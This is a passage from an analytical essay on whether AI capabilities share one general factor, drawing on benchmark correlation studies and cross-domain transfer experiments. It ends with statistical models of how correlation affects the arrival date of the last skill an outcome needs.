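Zhu's data are a better check on whether the general factor has collapsed since 2024. The 96 configurations are recent enough to have scores on new benchmarks such as GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The average correlation in this group is 0.79, which would be unlikely if the factor had collapsed, although the group covers a wider range of models than Krakauer's last period.

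### The tests that researchers use

Most tests in these studies consist of text and have answers that are easy to score. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because few models had been tested on it, and including it would have reduced the sample from 96 models to at most 66. None of the tests involves handling objects, managing people or working on a project for months.

Developers can also train for these benchmarks, and some of the questions leak into training data. This could raise correlations if some developers prepare their models for every well-known test and others don't. It could also lower them if a model has seen the questions from one test but not another.

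A review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which Zhu cites, found that only 53.4% come with any evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure the ability they are meant to measure. Only 16.0% include uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in their model comparisons.

Zhu tested whether four benchmarks meant to represent economically valuable work, such as GDPval and a test of customer service in banking, measure something that academic tests miss. If they did, they should form a factor of their own, but they did not. Zhu then removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Three factors predicted the four work benchmarks slightly better than one did, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where each test has a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the extra dimensions were not specific to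 work. With prediction methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted the work benchmarks better than three.

These four benchmarks therefore measure mostly the same thing as the academic ones. That could be good evidence that general capability carries over to paid work. Or the four benchmarks might resemble exams more than jobs, in which case we can learn little about work from their correlation with academic tests.

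Human preferences provide a partial check that doesn't rely on this kind of test. On the website LMArena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The capability estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* have a correlation of 0.70 with the resulting ranking across 69 models. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, so part of this correlation also comes from release date.

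### Tests designed for people

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) compared standard benchmarks with tests that developers are less likely to have trained for. In its first analysis, of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

They then tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on NeuroCognition, a new benchmark that adapts three psychological tests. In Raven's matrices, the model has to find the missing piece of a pattern. In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes that its earlier searches have ruled out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and detect when the rule changes. Each test has text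 and image versions.

A model's average result on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to less familiar tasks. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. Visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from what standard benchmarks measure. But with ten models, the 0.09 result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the link could still be as strong as those between ordinary benchmarks.

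The difference in scores between text and images is clearer. The best models matched or beat people on all three tests in text, but most models did worse with images. GPT-5's score on the box-searching test rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description that contained no new information to the images. The format had no significant effect on people's scores on that test, but they did much better on Raven's matrices as images (81% correct) than as text (43 to 44%).

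These models are about a year old. The best current models are much better at visual puzzles, but the results of *Humanity's First Exam* show that the weakness remains.

Human tests may also measure something different when a model takes them. In the box-searching test, people scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was the main difficulty. The models always received the full record, because they have no other way to know what happened on earlier turns, yet several still scored close to zero on the hard image version. The test therefore measures memory in people, but in models it mainly measures how well they use the information they are given.

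Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests are difficult for models and people. The typical rank correlation between two people was 0.79. The correlation with people was similar for GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79), but near zero or negative for the other eight models. Human-like patterns of difficulty might emerge as models improve, but two models are too few to show this, and the human comparison groups had only 9 to 11 participants.

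Kearns similarly warns against applying theories of human abilities directly to language models, and names the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This is a reason for caution about the profile of ten human abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Its scores may accurately describe what GPT-5 could do on each test, but abilities might not divide the same way in models as they do in people.

### Predicting stronger models

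Another way to test a pattern is to check it on models better than any in the original sample. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* for 11 methods that predict a model's score on a full benchmark from 50 of the benchmark's questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models.

The simplest method estimates a model's score on the full benchmark by averaging its results on 50 random questions. Its estimates were off by 4.8 points on average. A better method uses regression to learn from other models how results on those 50 questions relate to the full score. When the other models were chosen at random, this cut the error to 2.9 points.

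Zhang and colleagues then trained the methods only on the weaker half of the models and had them predict the scores of the top 30%. The regression method's error rose to 13.6 points, while the simple average, which doesn't use other models, was off by 4.6. Increasing the number of questions to 200 only reduced the regression method's error to 11.1 points, while the simple average's error fell to 2.0. The only learned method that still did slightly better than the simple average starts from that average and uses other models to correct it.

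This result may differ from the success of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress in predicting the scores of new releases because the two studies set different tasks and measured error differently. Zhang and colleagues tested only models stronger than every model the methods had learned from, whereas a new release can be weaker than existing models or closely related to one. They also reported average errors, which a few large misses can raise a great deal, while BenchPress's median error does not reveal such misses. Finally, they used a model's results on some of a benchmark's questions to predict its results on the rest, while BenchPress predicts scores on some benchmarks from scores on others.

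BenchPress also does worse on models without close peers, so the studies agree that predictions depend on having similar models to learn from. Part of the failure in the harder test probably comes from the regression method, which pulls its estimates towards the models it has already seen. The failure shows that a relationship learned from weaker models can be a bad guide to much stronger ones, but not that skills stop correlating in stronger models. The much stronger models matter most for anticipating dangerous capabilities.

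### Broad differences and small ones

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Kearns also used. Many of these models are variants of a few base models, which contributors have trained further, compressed or merged. Variants of the same base model share strengths and weaknesses, so the sample contains far less information than 4,000 independently built models would.

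Hardy and colleagues controlled for who had submitted each model and how they had trained it. The general factor remained strong whichever questions they sampled, and its relationship with model size was nearly the same across contributors. Some narrower differences remained. For example, training models to follow instructions improved the part of their instruction-following score that the general factor doesn't explain, but was associated with a decrease in the corresponding part of their score on a test of reasoning about stories.

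The controls left the overall ranking largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the original and adjusted rankings. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Models at the very top have similar scores, so small effects of training choices and measurement error can easily reorder them. This is another case of range restriction, where a general factor can be reliable across thousands of models but nearly useless for comparing the best few.

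The robust finding is therefore that a model much better than another on one text test is usually better on the rest, even if the two are similar in age or size. After researchers control for date or size, the average correlation is about 0.5 in Kearns's data and 0.7 in Krakauer's, so a model's result on one test accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variance in another. The higher estimates, in which a single factor accounts for 75 to 90% of the variance, depend partly on comparing old models with new ones. There is not yet enough data to tell whether the pattern extends to visual reasoning or to work that benchmarks don't cover.

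## Whether the shared factor is one ability or many skills trained together

A correlation that remains after controlling for model age and size still needs an explanation. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and the work needed to improve one is unrelated to the work needed to improve another. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

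AI has looked at some times like a set of separate skills and at others like one general ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. But when developers began to scale up language models, training them to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text was enough for them to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one general ability or many separate skills trained together. In the earlier formula for the correlation between two tests, r = G² / (G² + S²), G was the spread of general capability across models and S was the spread specific to one test. The formula would also hold if there were no general capability, each developer split its budget evenly among all skills, and a skill's level depended only on the money spent on it and some luck. G would then be the spread due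 to budgets and S the spread due to luck. If differences in budget mattered much more than luck, every pair of skills would correlate strongly, even though teaching a model chemistry would do nothing for its coding.

### Epoch AI's component analysis

Epoch AI looked for evidence in the variance that the first component doesn't explain. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all of its weights were positive.

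Epoch AI's share of one half is well below the 70 to 90% in many other studies. Epoch AI doesn't discuss the difference, but its choice of data probably explains much of it. It left out older benchmarks and models with few scores, which narrows the range of capability and so lowers correlations. It also included video, computer use and a factory-building game, while most other studies used only text. Filling in missing scores could have raised or lowered the share.

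The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Models score high on it if they are relatively good at office work and computer use, and low if they are relatively good at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models were not exceptional.

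This is very weak evidence, because the component is borderline and may partly come from the way Epoch AI filled in missing scores. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores are estimated from theirs, which makes the family look more distinctive. The second factor in BenchPress is better supported because it improves predictions of hidden scores, but it doesn't show what causes the differences either. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which would be partly wasted if a single ability improved everything. But it notes that developers might be spending this money even if the training transfers well.

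### The same dispute about people

For more than a century, psychologists have disagreed about what causes the general factor. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Spearman believed that this capacity exists and described it as a kind of mental energy. Three other theories accept the pattern but explain it without a single cause.

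Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. In mutualism, a theory from 2006, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily and learns new words from reading. According to process overlap theory, from 2016, different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, especially those that control attention, so a weakness in these processes limits performance on many tests.

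Thomson's idea works with only four abilities. Suppose that A, B, C and D are completely independent of one another and vary equally across test-takers. Each test score is the sum of three of them:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Test 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Test 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Test 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so every pair correlates at 2/3. The first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 2/3) / 4, or 75%, of the variance by the earlier formula. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, even though no ability contributes to all four tests. The "general factor" is only the sum A + B + C + D.

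*A complex network framework to model cognition (2018)* compares a shared factor that is a sum of separate skills to socio-economic status, which researchers calculate from education, job, neighbourhood and salary. Status calculated this way summarises a person's salary and education without causing either.

Some evidence that seems to favour a single cause also fits Thomson's theory. Krakauer cites a finding that general factors from different sets of human tests correlate at more than 0.95. But if each set is broad enough to draw on nearly all of the small abilities, the factors will correlate closely even without a common cause.

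Krakauer tries to settle the question for AI by removing the first component and checking whether the remaining correlations are stable over time. Stability would suggest that they reflect something about how models work rather than an accident of which models were in the sample. He calls the result mixed. In his data from four tests, four of the six correlations kept the same sign in two successive periods, and all four were negative.

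However, negative correlations are almost guaranteed here. Removing a component with nearly equal weights makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. With four tests, the average remaining correlation has to be about −1/3, whatever the models are like. Both periods also had very few models.

In the four-ability example, an experiment would show whether one ability or several lay behind the test scores, which the correlations cannot show. If training raised ability A by one standard deviation, scores on the first three tests would each rise by 0.58 standard deviations and the fourth would not change. If a single ability lay behind all four tests, raising it would improve all four scores.

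### Training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers have run many such experiments on language models since 2025, mostly using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model only on mathematics. Its score on a set of competition math problems rose from 60.4% to 87.8%. Its scores also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems.

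The training method mattered as much as the subject. When Huan and colleagues instead had the base model imitate a larger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems, it reached 85.0% on the competition problems. But its scores fell to 21.9% on programming and from 69.2% to 42.3% on following instructions. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the deep world, in which a model that improves at one thing improves at everything.

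Training on other tasks can also improve a model's mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts at a time. Training on open-ended chat, with a second model rating the replies, raised its mathematics score from 71.6 to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% it reached after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics also raised its score on simple programming tasks from 58.5 to 82.9%.

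Training on other skills improved conversation less. On a test in which another AI model judges replies, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after mathematics training and to 61.2% after chat training, so mathematics training produced a little under half the gain that chat training did. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%, so more training of this kind might not produce the rest.

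Training on 5,000 chat prompts more likely brought out abilities the model had already acquired from its original training text than taught it much new mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation for their results in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models separately on six domains. The models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the original training text, even when the examples came from another domain. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only when trained on examples from the same domain.

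The difference was very large for zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. A model trained on all six domains scored 39.4%, while three models of the same size, trained by other groups mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1.0% or less. Even within mathematics and code, training in other domains improved scores less on harder tests.

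These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Training on a huge amount of text gives a model many abilities at once, and practice at almost anything can make some of them easier to use. Abilities that the text barely covers need separate training.

Transfer to less formal subjects seems weaker still. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains that the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. In a controlled experiment with a small model, training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but not on law, finance or medicine. Training on the less formal subjects also improved performance on mathematics and code.

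Training an AI agent in one environment can make it much worse in another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in simulated environments described in text. Training on household tasks raised its success rate on them by 47 percentage points but lowered its success rate at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. In a second experiment, they first gave the model examples from three of the four environments, then trained it in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. Its success rate fell in all twelve cases.

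The losses in the second experiment were smaller in the environments the examples had covered, so a little training can protect a skill. Adding irrelevant details to the household environment, such as the colour of a wall, limited the fall in shopping performance to 23.8%. Similarity of subject mattered less than one might expect, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved the other skills better than training on realistic household tasks did.

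Results conflict on whether mathematics training improves coding. *Can One Domain Help Others? (2025)* reports that it helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, while Huan and Yin and their colleagues saw coding improve. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N (2026)*, models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions got better at picking code after practice with mathematics, but practice with code helped little with mathematics. A single ability should not produce such lopsided transfer, although noisier rewards in coding could explain part of it.

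All of these experiments used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and far less training than leading developers use. Transfer could be stronger in larger models. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but that range is narrow compared with the gap between them and the best current models.

### Practice at the test

Some apparent transfer may come from familiarity with a type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a mathematics base model with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model.

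Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one example with its answer. Each model next practised on the test questions without seeing the answers, and was rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer. After this practice, the lead nearly disappeared. Memorising the test can't explain this, because models that practised on half of the questions did about equally well on the other half. Models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions kept an advantage, so not all of the original gains came from familiarity with the test.

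Practice had a similar effect on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, where a base model that scored poorly at first became about as accurate as doctors. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unfamiliar with a task, in which case a little training might close the gap quickly.

Preparing models equally for each benchmark also strengthens the general factor. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) trained 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Much of the variance outside the first component may therefore come from differences in what developers have prepared their models for. *Leaderboard Incentives* points out that public rankings reward developers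 for this kind of preparation.

One dimension explains nearly all the variation once all models have had the same training, but the models needed separate training for each benchmark, so this supports the deep world less than it first seems to. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model does after such training, which they call its potential. A model could have a strong general ability to learn and still lack any particular skill until somebody teaches it. The study also compares models as weak as GPT-2 with much stronger ones, which raises the first component's share, and its benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice.

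### Cotra and Narayanan on transfer

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much such learning can achieve without experience of the real task. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks developers might train models mostly on games, code and simulations, where data are easy to get. If the skills transfer well, ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples a model needs to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to 10,000.

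Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects much of the learning to happen inside organisations doing real work. This would limit how fast AI advances, because organisations take time to generate experience and are reluctant to let a system make serious mistakes. He adds that the harm errors cause matters separately from the supply of data. A research assistant that writes a flawed report does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing.

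They agree on much of what would count as evidence. Narayanan would change his mind if developers produced, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world capability such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also count substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks as strong evidence against his view. *REASONING GYM (2025)* is a small step in this direction. Training a small model on games improved its algebra results by 21.8%, even though it did poorly at the games. But algebra, like the games, has clear answers that a program can check, so it isn't the kind of open-ended task Narayanan has in mind.

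Cotra explains that better evidence is hard to get because researchers can't measure transfer without knowing what a model was trained on, and developers don't publish this. One suggestion is to give a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training and see how well it learns the language. Cotra found an existing attempt at this unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent.

She also suggests that models are held back in many areas because they are weak at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from few examples. If they reached human level in both, many other skills might improve at about the same time, and the contingent world could then come to resemble the deep one.

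### What happens to a skill nobody trains

If the shared factor is one deep ability, a neglected skill improves as a side effect of work on other skills. It may still reach its threshold late if models started out especially weak at it, but it will get there even if nobody wants it to. If the factor is contingent, reflecting many skills trained together, a neglected skill can lag for as long as nobody trains it. Epoch AI expects broad progress even in that case, but only while developers can keep paying for every improvement.

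Most of the experiments fall between these extremes, so the amount of transfer matters. Suppose that developers raise the skills they train at a steady rate, and that a neglected skill gains a fraction t of this through transfer. If all skills start equally far below their thresholds and the trained ones get there after T years, the neglected one takes T / t years. Its lag is:

lag = T × (1/t − 1)

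With T = 2 years, the lag is 2 years if half the improvement transfers, 6 years if a quarter does, and 18 years if a tenth does. If nothing transfers, models never gain the skill. As in the invented table of four models, the skills correlate perfectly if anything transfers, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the lag is 2 years or 18.

This arithmetic assumes that developers continue to neglect the skill. If they start to train it, the lag depends on how much training the skill needs. That could be very little if the model already has most of the underlying ability.

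Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that developers have not trained them for and checking whether the scores follow general capability. It warns that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model. The test would be more informative if repeated on successive models. Steady improvement without any relevant training would favour the view that the shared factor is one ability. If scores stayed flat while other skills improved, that would favour the view that it reflects many skills trained together.

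Developers know what is in their training data, so they could run a more decisive experiment. They could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one gets no specialised training in a chosen skill, and compare the copies on that skill. If the copy without that training did nearly as well as the other, the shared factor would largely reflect abilities that transfer between skills. If it barely improved, the correlation between that skill and the others would mostly reflect developers' decisions to train them together.

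## How correlation affects the delay of the last required skill

An outcome that requires several skills is out of reach until AI systems have the last one. If the skills' arrival dates are closely correlated, the last should come soon after the others. But some skills may need more general progress than others, and correlation does not remove the delay this causes. Two simple models treat these effects separately. Their dates, thresholds and correlations are invented, so the results illustrate how the delay behaves and are not forecasts.

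### Skills with the same expected date

Suppose an outcome requires five skills, and a forecaster expects each to reach its threshold in 2035, with a standard deviation of 3 years. Each skill then has about a two-in-three chance of reaching its threshold between 2032 and 2038.

The forecaster should still expect the last skill to arrive after 2035, because one late skill is enough to delay the outcome. Each skill has an even chance of being late. If the dates are independent, the chance that none is late is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

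To see what correlation changes, we can split the uncertainty about each date into a shared part and a part specific to the skill:

date of skill i = expected date + s × (√r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ)

Here s is the standard deviation of each date, and r is the correlation between any two dates. Z₀ and the Zᵢ are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z₀ represents whatever speeds up or delays all the skills together, such as the supply of chips, and Zᵢ represents whatever affects only skill i.

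The shared part moves every date by the same amount, so it has no effect on how far apart the dates are. The last skill is therefore the one with the largest Zᵢ. Since Z₀ averages zero, the last skill arrives on average this long after the expected date:

average delay = s × √(1 − r) × e(n)

The factor e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Owen and Steck derived the general relationship, which also covers negative correlations, in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1962).

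To calculate e(n), we need the chance that the largest number is close to x. That happens when one of the n numbers is close to x and the other n − 1 are below it. With φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) for the chance that a number is below x, this gives:

e(n) = ∫ x × n × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ × φ(x) dx

*Exact Lower Moments of Order Statistics in Small Samples* (Jones, 1948) gives exact values for small n, such as 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, for three skills. A longer table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, by the writer Gwern, gives 1.16 for five skills and 1.54 for ten.

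For five skills and a standard deviation of 3 years, the averages are:

| Correlation between dates (r) | Last skill after the expected date | Wait between fourth and fifth skill | Wait between first and last skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 2.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.99 | 0.35 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

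Because of the square root, the delay falls slowly at first as correlation rises. A correlation of 0.5 shortens it by only 29%, and it takes a correlation of 0.75 to halve it. Small increases matter much more when the correlation is already close to 1. The delay at 0.99 is less than a third of the delay at 0.9.

The wait between the last two skills follows from e(n). Suppose we drop one of the n skills at random. There is a 1 in n chance that it was the last to arrive, in which case the outcome becomes possible as soon as the second-to-last skill arrives. On average, dropping a skill therefore saves 1/n of the wait between the last two, so that wait is:

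s × √(1 − r) × n × (e(n) − e(n − 1))

If the arrival times of five independent skills are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 years, the last skill arrives on average 3 × 5 × (1.163 − 1.029), or 2.0, years after the fourth. Here, 1.163 and 1.029 are the expected maximums of five and four standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral for the expected positions of the other skills.

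Correlation brings the last skill closer to the others but makes its arrival date harder to predict. With five independent skills, that date has a standard deviation of 2.0 years, because early and late surprises partly cancel. At r = 0.9, the standard deviation is 2.9 years. The chance that all five skills arrive at least 3 years ahead of schedule rises from 0.01% to about 8%.

### Slepian's inequality

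The formula assumes that every pair of dates has the same correlation. But the dates for coding and mathematics might be closely linked, while the date for handling laboratory equipment depends mostly on other things. A result David Slepian published in 1962 covers such cases.

Slepian's inequality compares two sets of normally distributed arrival dates with the same averages and standard deviations. If each pair of skills is at least as strongly correlated in the first set as in the second, the chance that all the skills have arrived by any given date is at least as high in the first set. The last skill therefore arrives no later on average in the first set than in the second.

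*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the largest of many independent numbers is usually well above average, because each is another chance of a high value. But if all the numbers are copies of a single one, the largest is that number, which is above average only half the time. In the example with five skills, the chance that all five arrive by 2035 is 3% at r = 0, 17% at 0.5, 35% at 0.9 and 50% at 1.

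The inequality is useful when a forecaster knows the correlations only roughly. If every pairwise correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, the average delay must be between 1.1 and 2.5 years.

A related result, the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, uses the typical difference between two dates. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) states that larger distances between the variables mean a larger expected maximum. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference. When the dates have equal standard deviations and the same expected date, it equals s × √(2(1 − r)). With s = 3 years, that is 4.2 years for independent dates and 1.3 years at r = 0.9. The inequality doesn't require equal standard deviations. *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* also covers skills with different expected dates, as long as each skill has the same expected date in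 both sets being compared.

### Heavy tails

All of this assumes that the dates follow a normal distribution, in which very long delays are extremely rare. In a distribution with a heavier tail, a skill might usually arrive on time but occasionally be delayed by decades.

Suppose the five dates are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99, but each skill also has an independent 5% chance of hitting an obstacle that takes 20 years to overcome. The chance that at least one skill gets stuck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The other 77% of the time, the last skill arrives about eight months after the first. The average gap between the first and last skill is about five years, which isn't typical of either case. If the same obstacle always delayed all five skills, they would arrive 20 years late but still close together.

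Forecasters use heavy-tailed distributions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates how long AI would take to progress from mastering a set of AI research tasks to outperforming the best human programmers at AI companies. One of the steps was learning to work without feedback such as ready-made tests. Lifland's median for this step was 6 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. Under the lognormal distribution they used, the mean is about 21 months.

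If the dates are not normally distributed, s and r are not enough to calculate the delay. Suppose one of five skills will arrive 7.5 years after the other four, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each date then has a standard deviation of 3 years, and each pair has a correlation of −0.25. If the dates were normal with those values, the average delay would be 3.9 years, but here the last skill always arrives 6 years after the average date. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) studies how far apart the first and last values can be on average when only their means and variances are known.

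Slepian's inequality can fail for non-Gaussian distributions, so a higher correlation doesn't guarantee a shorter delay. *Comparison inequalities on Wiener space* (2013) proves similar inequalities for some of these distributions, but only under stronger conditions on how the variables depend on one another.

### Skills that need different amounts of progress

Even perfect correlation removes only the part of the delay that comes from uncertainty. The second model leaves out uncertainty altogether. Let G be the general level of the best models, and let each skill rise in a straight line with it:

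level of skill i = bᵢ + aᵢ × G

The constant bᵢ sets where the skill starts, and aᵢ is how much it gains from each point of general progress. If hᵢ is the skill's threshold, the skill arrives when:

G = (hᵢ − bᵢ) / aᵢ

Here are three skills with the same threshold:

| Skill | Starting level (b) | Gain per point of G (a) | Threshold (h) | G needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
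| B | −5 | 0.5 | 50 | 110 |
| C | 10 | 0.25 | 50 | 160 |

Across models with different values of G, the three skills correlate perfectly. Skill B requires 10 more points of G than skill A, and skill C requires 50 more than skill B. If G rises by 15 points a year, B arrives about 0.7 years after A, and C arrives about 3.3 years after B. If G rises by 30 points a year instead, the waits halve to about 0.3 and 1.7 years, but the correlation stays the same.

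The model also shows how a gap turns into a lag. When skill A reaches its threshold, skill B is at 45 and skill C is at 35, so they are 5 and 15 points short. Skill C has three times as far to go, but it takes six times as long because it gains only half as much from each point of G. In general:

lag = gap / (aᵢ × speed of G)

METR's 50-fold gap between software and computer use was converted to a lag of about two years in the same way, by dividing it by a growth rate.

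A real forecast would include both known differences between skills and uncertainty about their dates. Suppose the dates of two skills each have a standard deviation of 3 years. If the forecaster expects both skills at the same time, the average gap between their dates is 3.4 years when the dates are independent, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.1 years. If the forecaster expects one skill four years after the other, the same correlation reduces the average gap only from 4.8 to 4.0 years.

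### Correlated scores and correlated dates

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but using this value for r would be a mistake because r describes a different correlation. With five skills and a standard deviation of 3 years, the mistake would produce an average delay of 1.8 years.

The 0.73 is a correlation across models, whereas the r in the formula is a correlation between uncertain dates. For example, r describes how much later we should expect chemistry to arrive if coding arrives two years later than we thought. Each skill arrives only once, so forecasters have no repeated outcomes to calculate r from and must estimate it by judgement.

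Lifland and Jurkovic judged that the difficulties of the steps in their simulation were probably linked, so they drew the steps' durations with a positive correlation. The steps happen in sequence, each strictly harder than the last, so the simulation adds their durations. Positive correlation does not change the average of a sum, though it makes very short and very long totals more likely. It shortens the average delay only when the skills develop in parallel and the outcome depends on the last one to arrive.

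Even as a summary of beliefs, r can mislead without s, because the delay depends on s × √(1 − r), the standard deviation of the part of each date that is specific to one skill. If that standard deviation is 1 year, then r is 0.5 when the shared part also has a standard deviation of 1 year, and 0.9 when the shared part has one of 3 years. The average delay for five skills is 1.16 years in both cases. A forecaster who becomes less sure about the overall pace of AI therefore has a higher r, but no reason to expect the skills to arrive closer together.

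Standardised scores also leave out the information that the threshold model needs. For skills A, B and C, which all have a positive a, standardising across a group of models gives:

standardised level = (G − average G) / standard deviation of G

Both a and b have cancelled out, and h was never part of the calculation. All three skills now have identical scores, which don't show that one skill needs a general level of 100 and another 160. Their correlation is 1, so the first formula would give a delay of zero, but the last skill actually arrives four years after the first.

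The error can also go the other way. Suppose half of this year's models specialise in coding and the other half in chemistry, so that scores on the two skills are negatively correlated. If a chip shortage delayed every developer by two years, both skills would arrive late, so their arrival dates could still be strongly correlated.

### Finding the missing numbers

Researchers can estimate a and b by measuring the same skill in many successive models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for benchmark scores. If a purpose requires a score of p on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a, we can solve the paper's formula for the capability C at which models reach that score:

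C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

For a required score of 90%, the logarithm is 2.2. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, models need 1.1 more units of capability to score 90% than to score 50%. With a slope of 6, they need 0.37 more units. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in the paper's data, so the wait between 50% and 90% would be two years on the first benchmark and eight months on the second. These slopes are invented, but the method estimates a slope for every benchmark.

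The paper also relates capability to METR's time horizons, with a line that accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon:

ln(horizon in minutes) = −4.58 + 3.69 × C

This has the form of the threshold model, with b = −4.58 and a = 3.69. A one-hour horizon requires a capability of 2.35, and an eight-hour horizon requires 2.91. If one purpose requires a one-hour horizon and another requires eight hours, the lag between them is 0.56 units divided by the speed of progress, or about a year at 0.55 units a year.

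These estimates are least reliable for the skills that lag furthest behind. Most models score near zero on new and hard benchmarks, and according to the paper, its method probably overestimates their difficulty. A forecaster who relied on those values would predict too late a date for the last skill.

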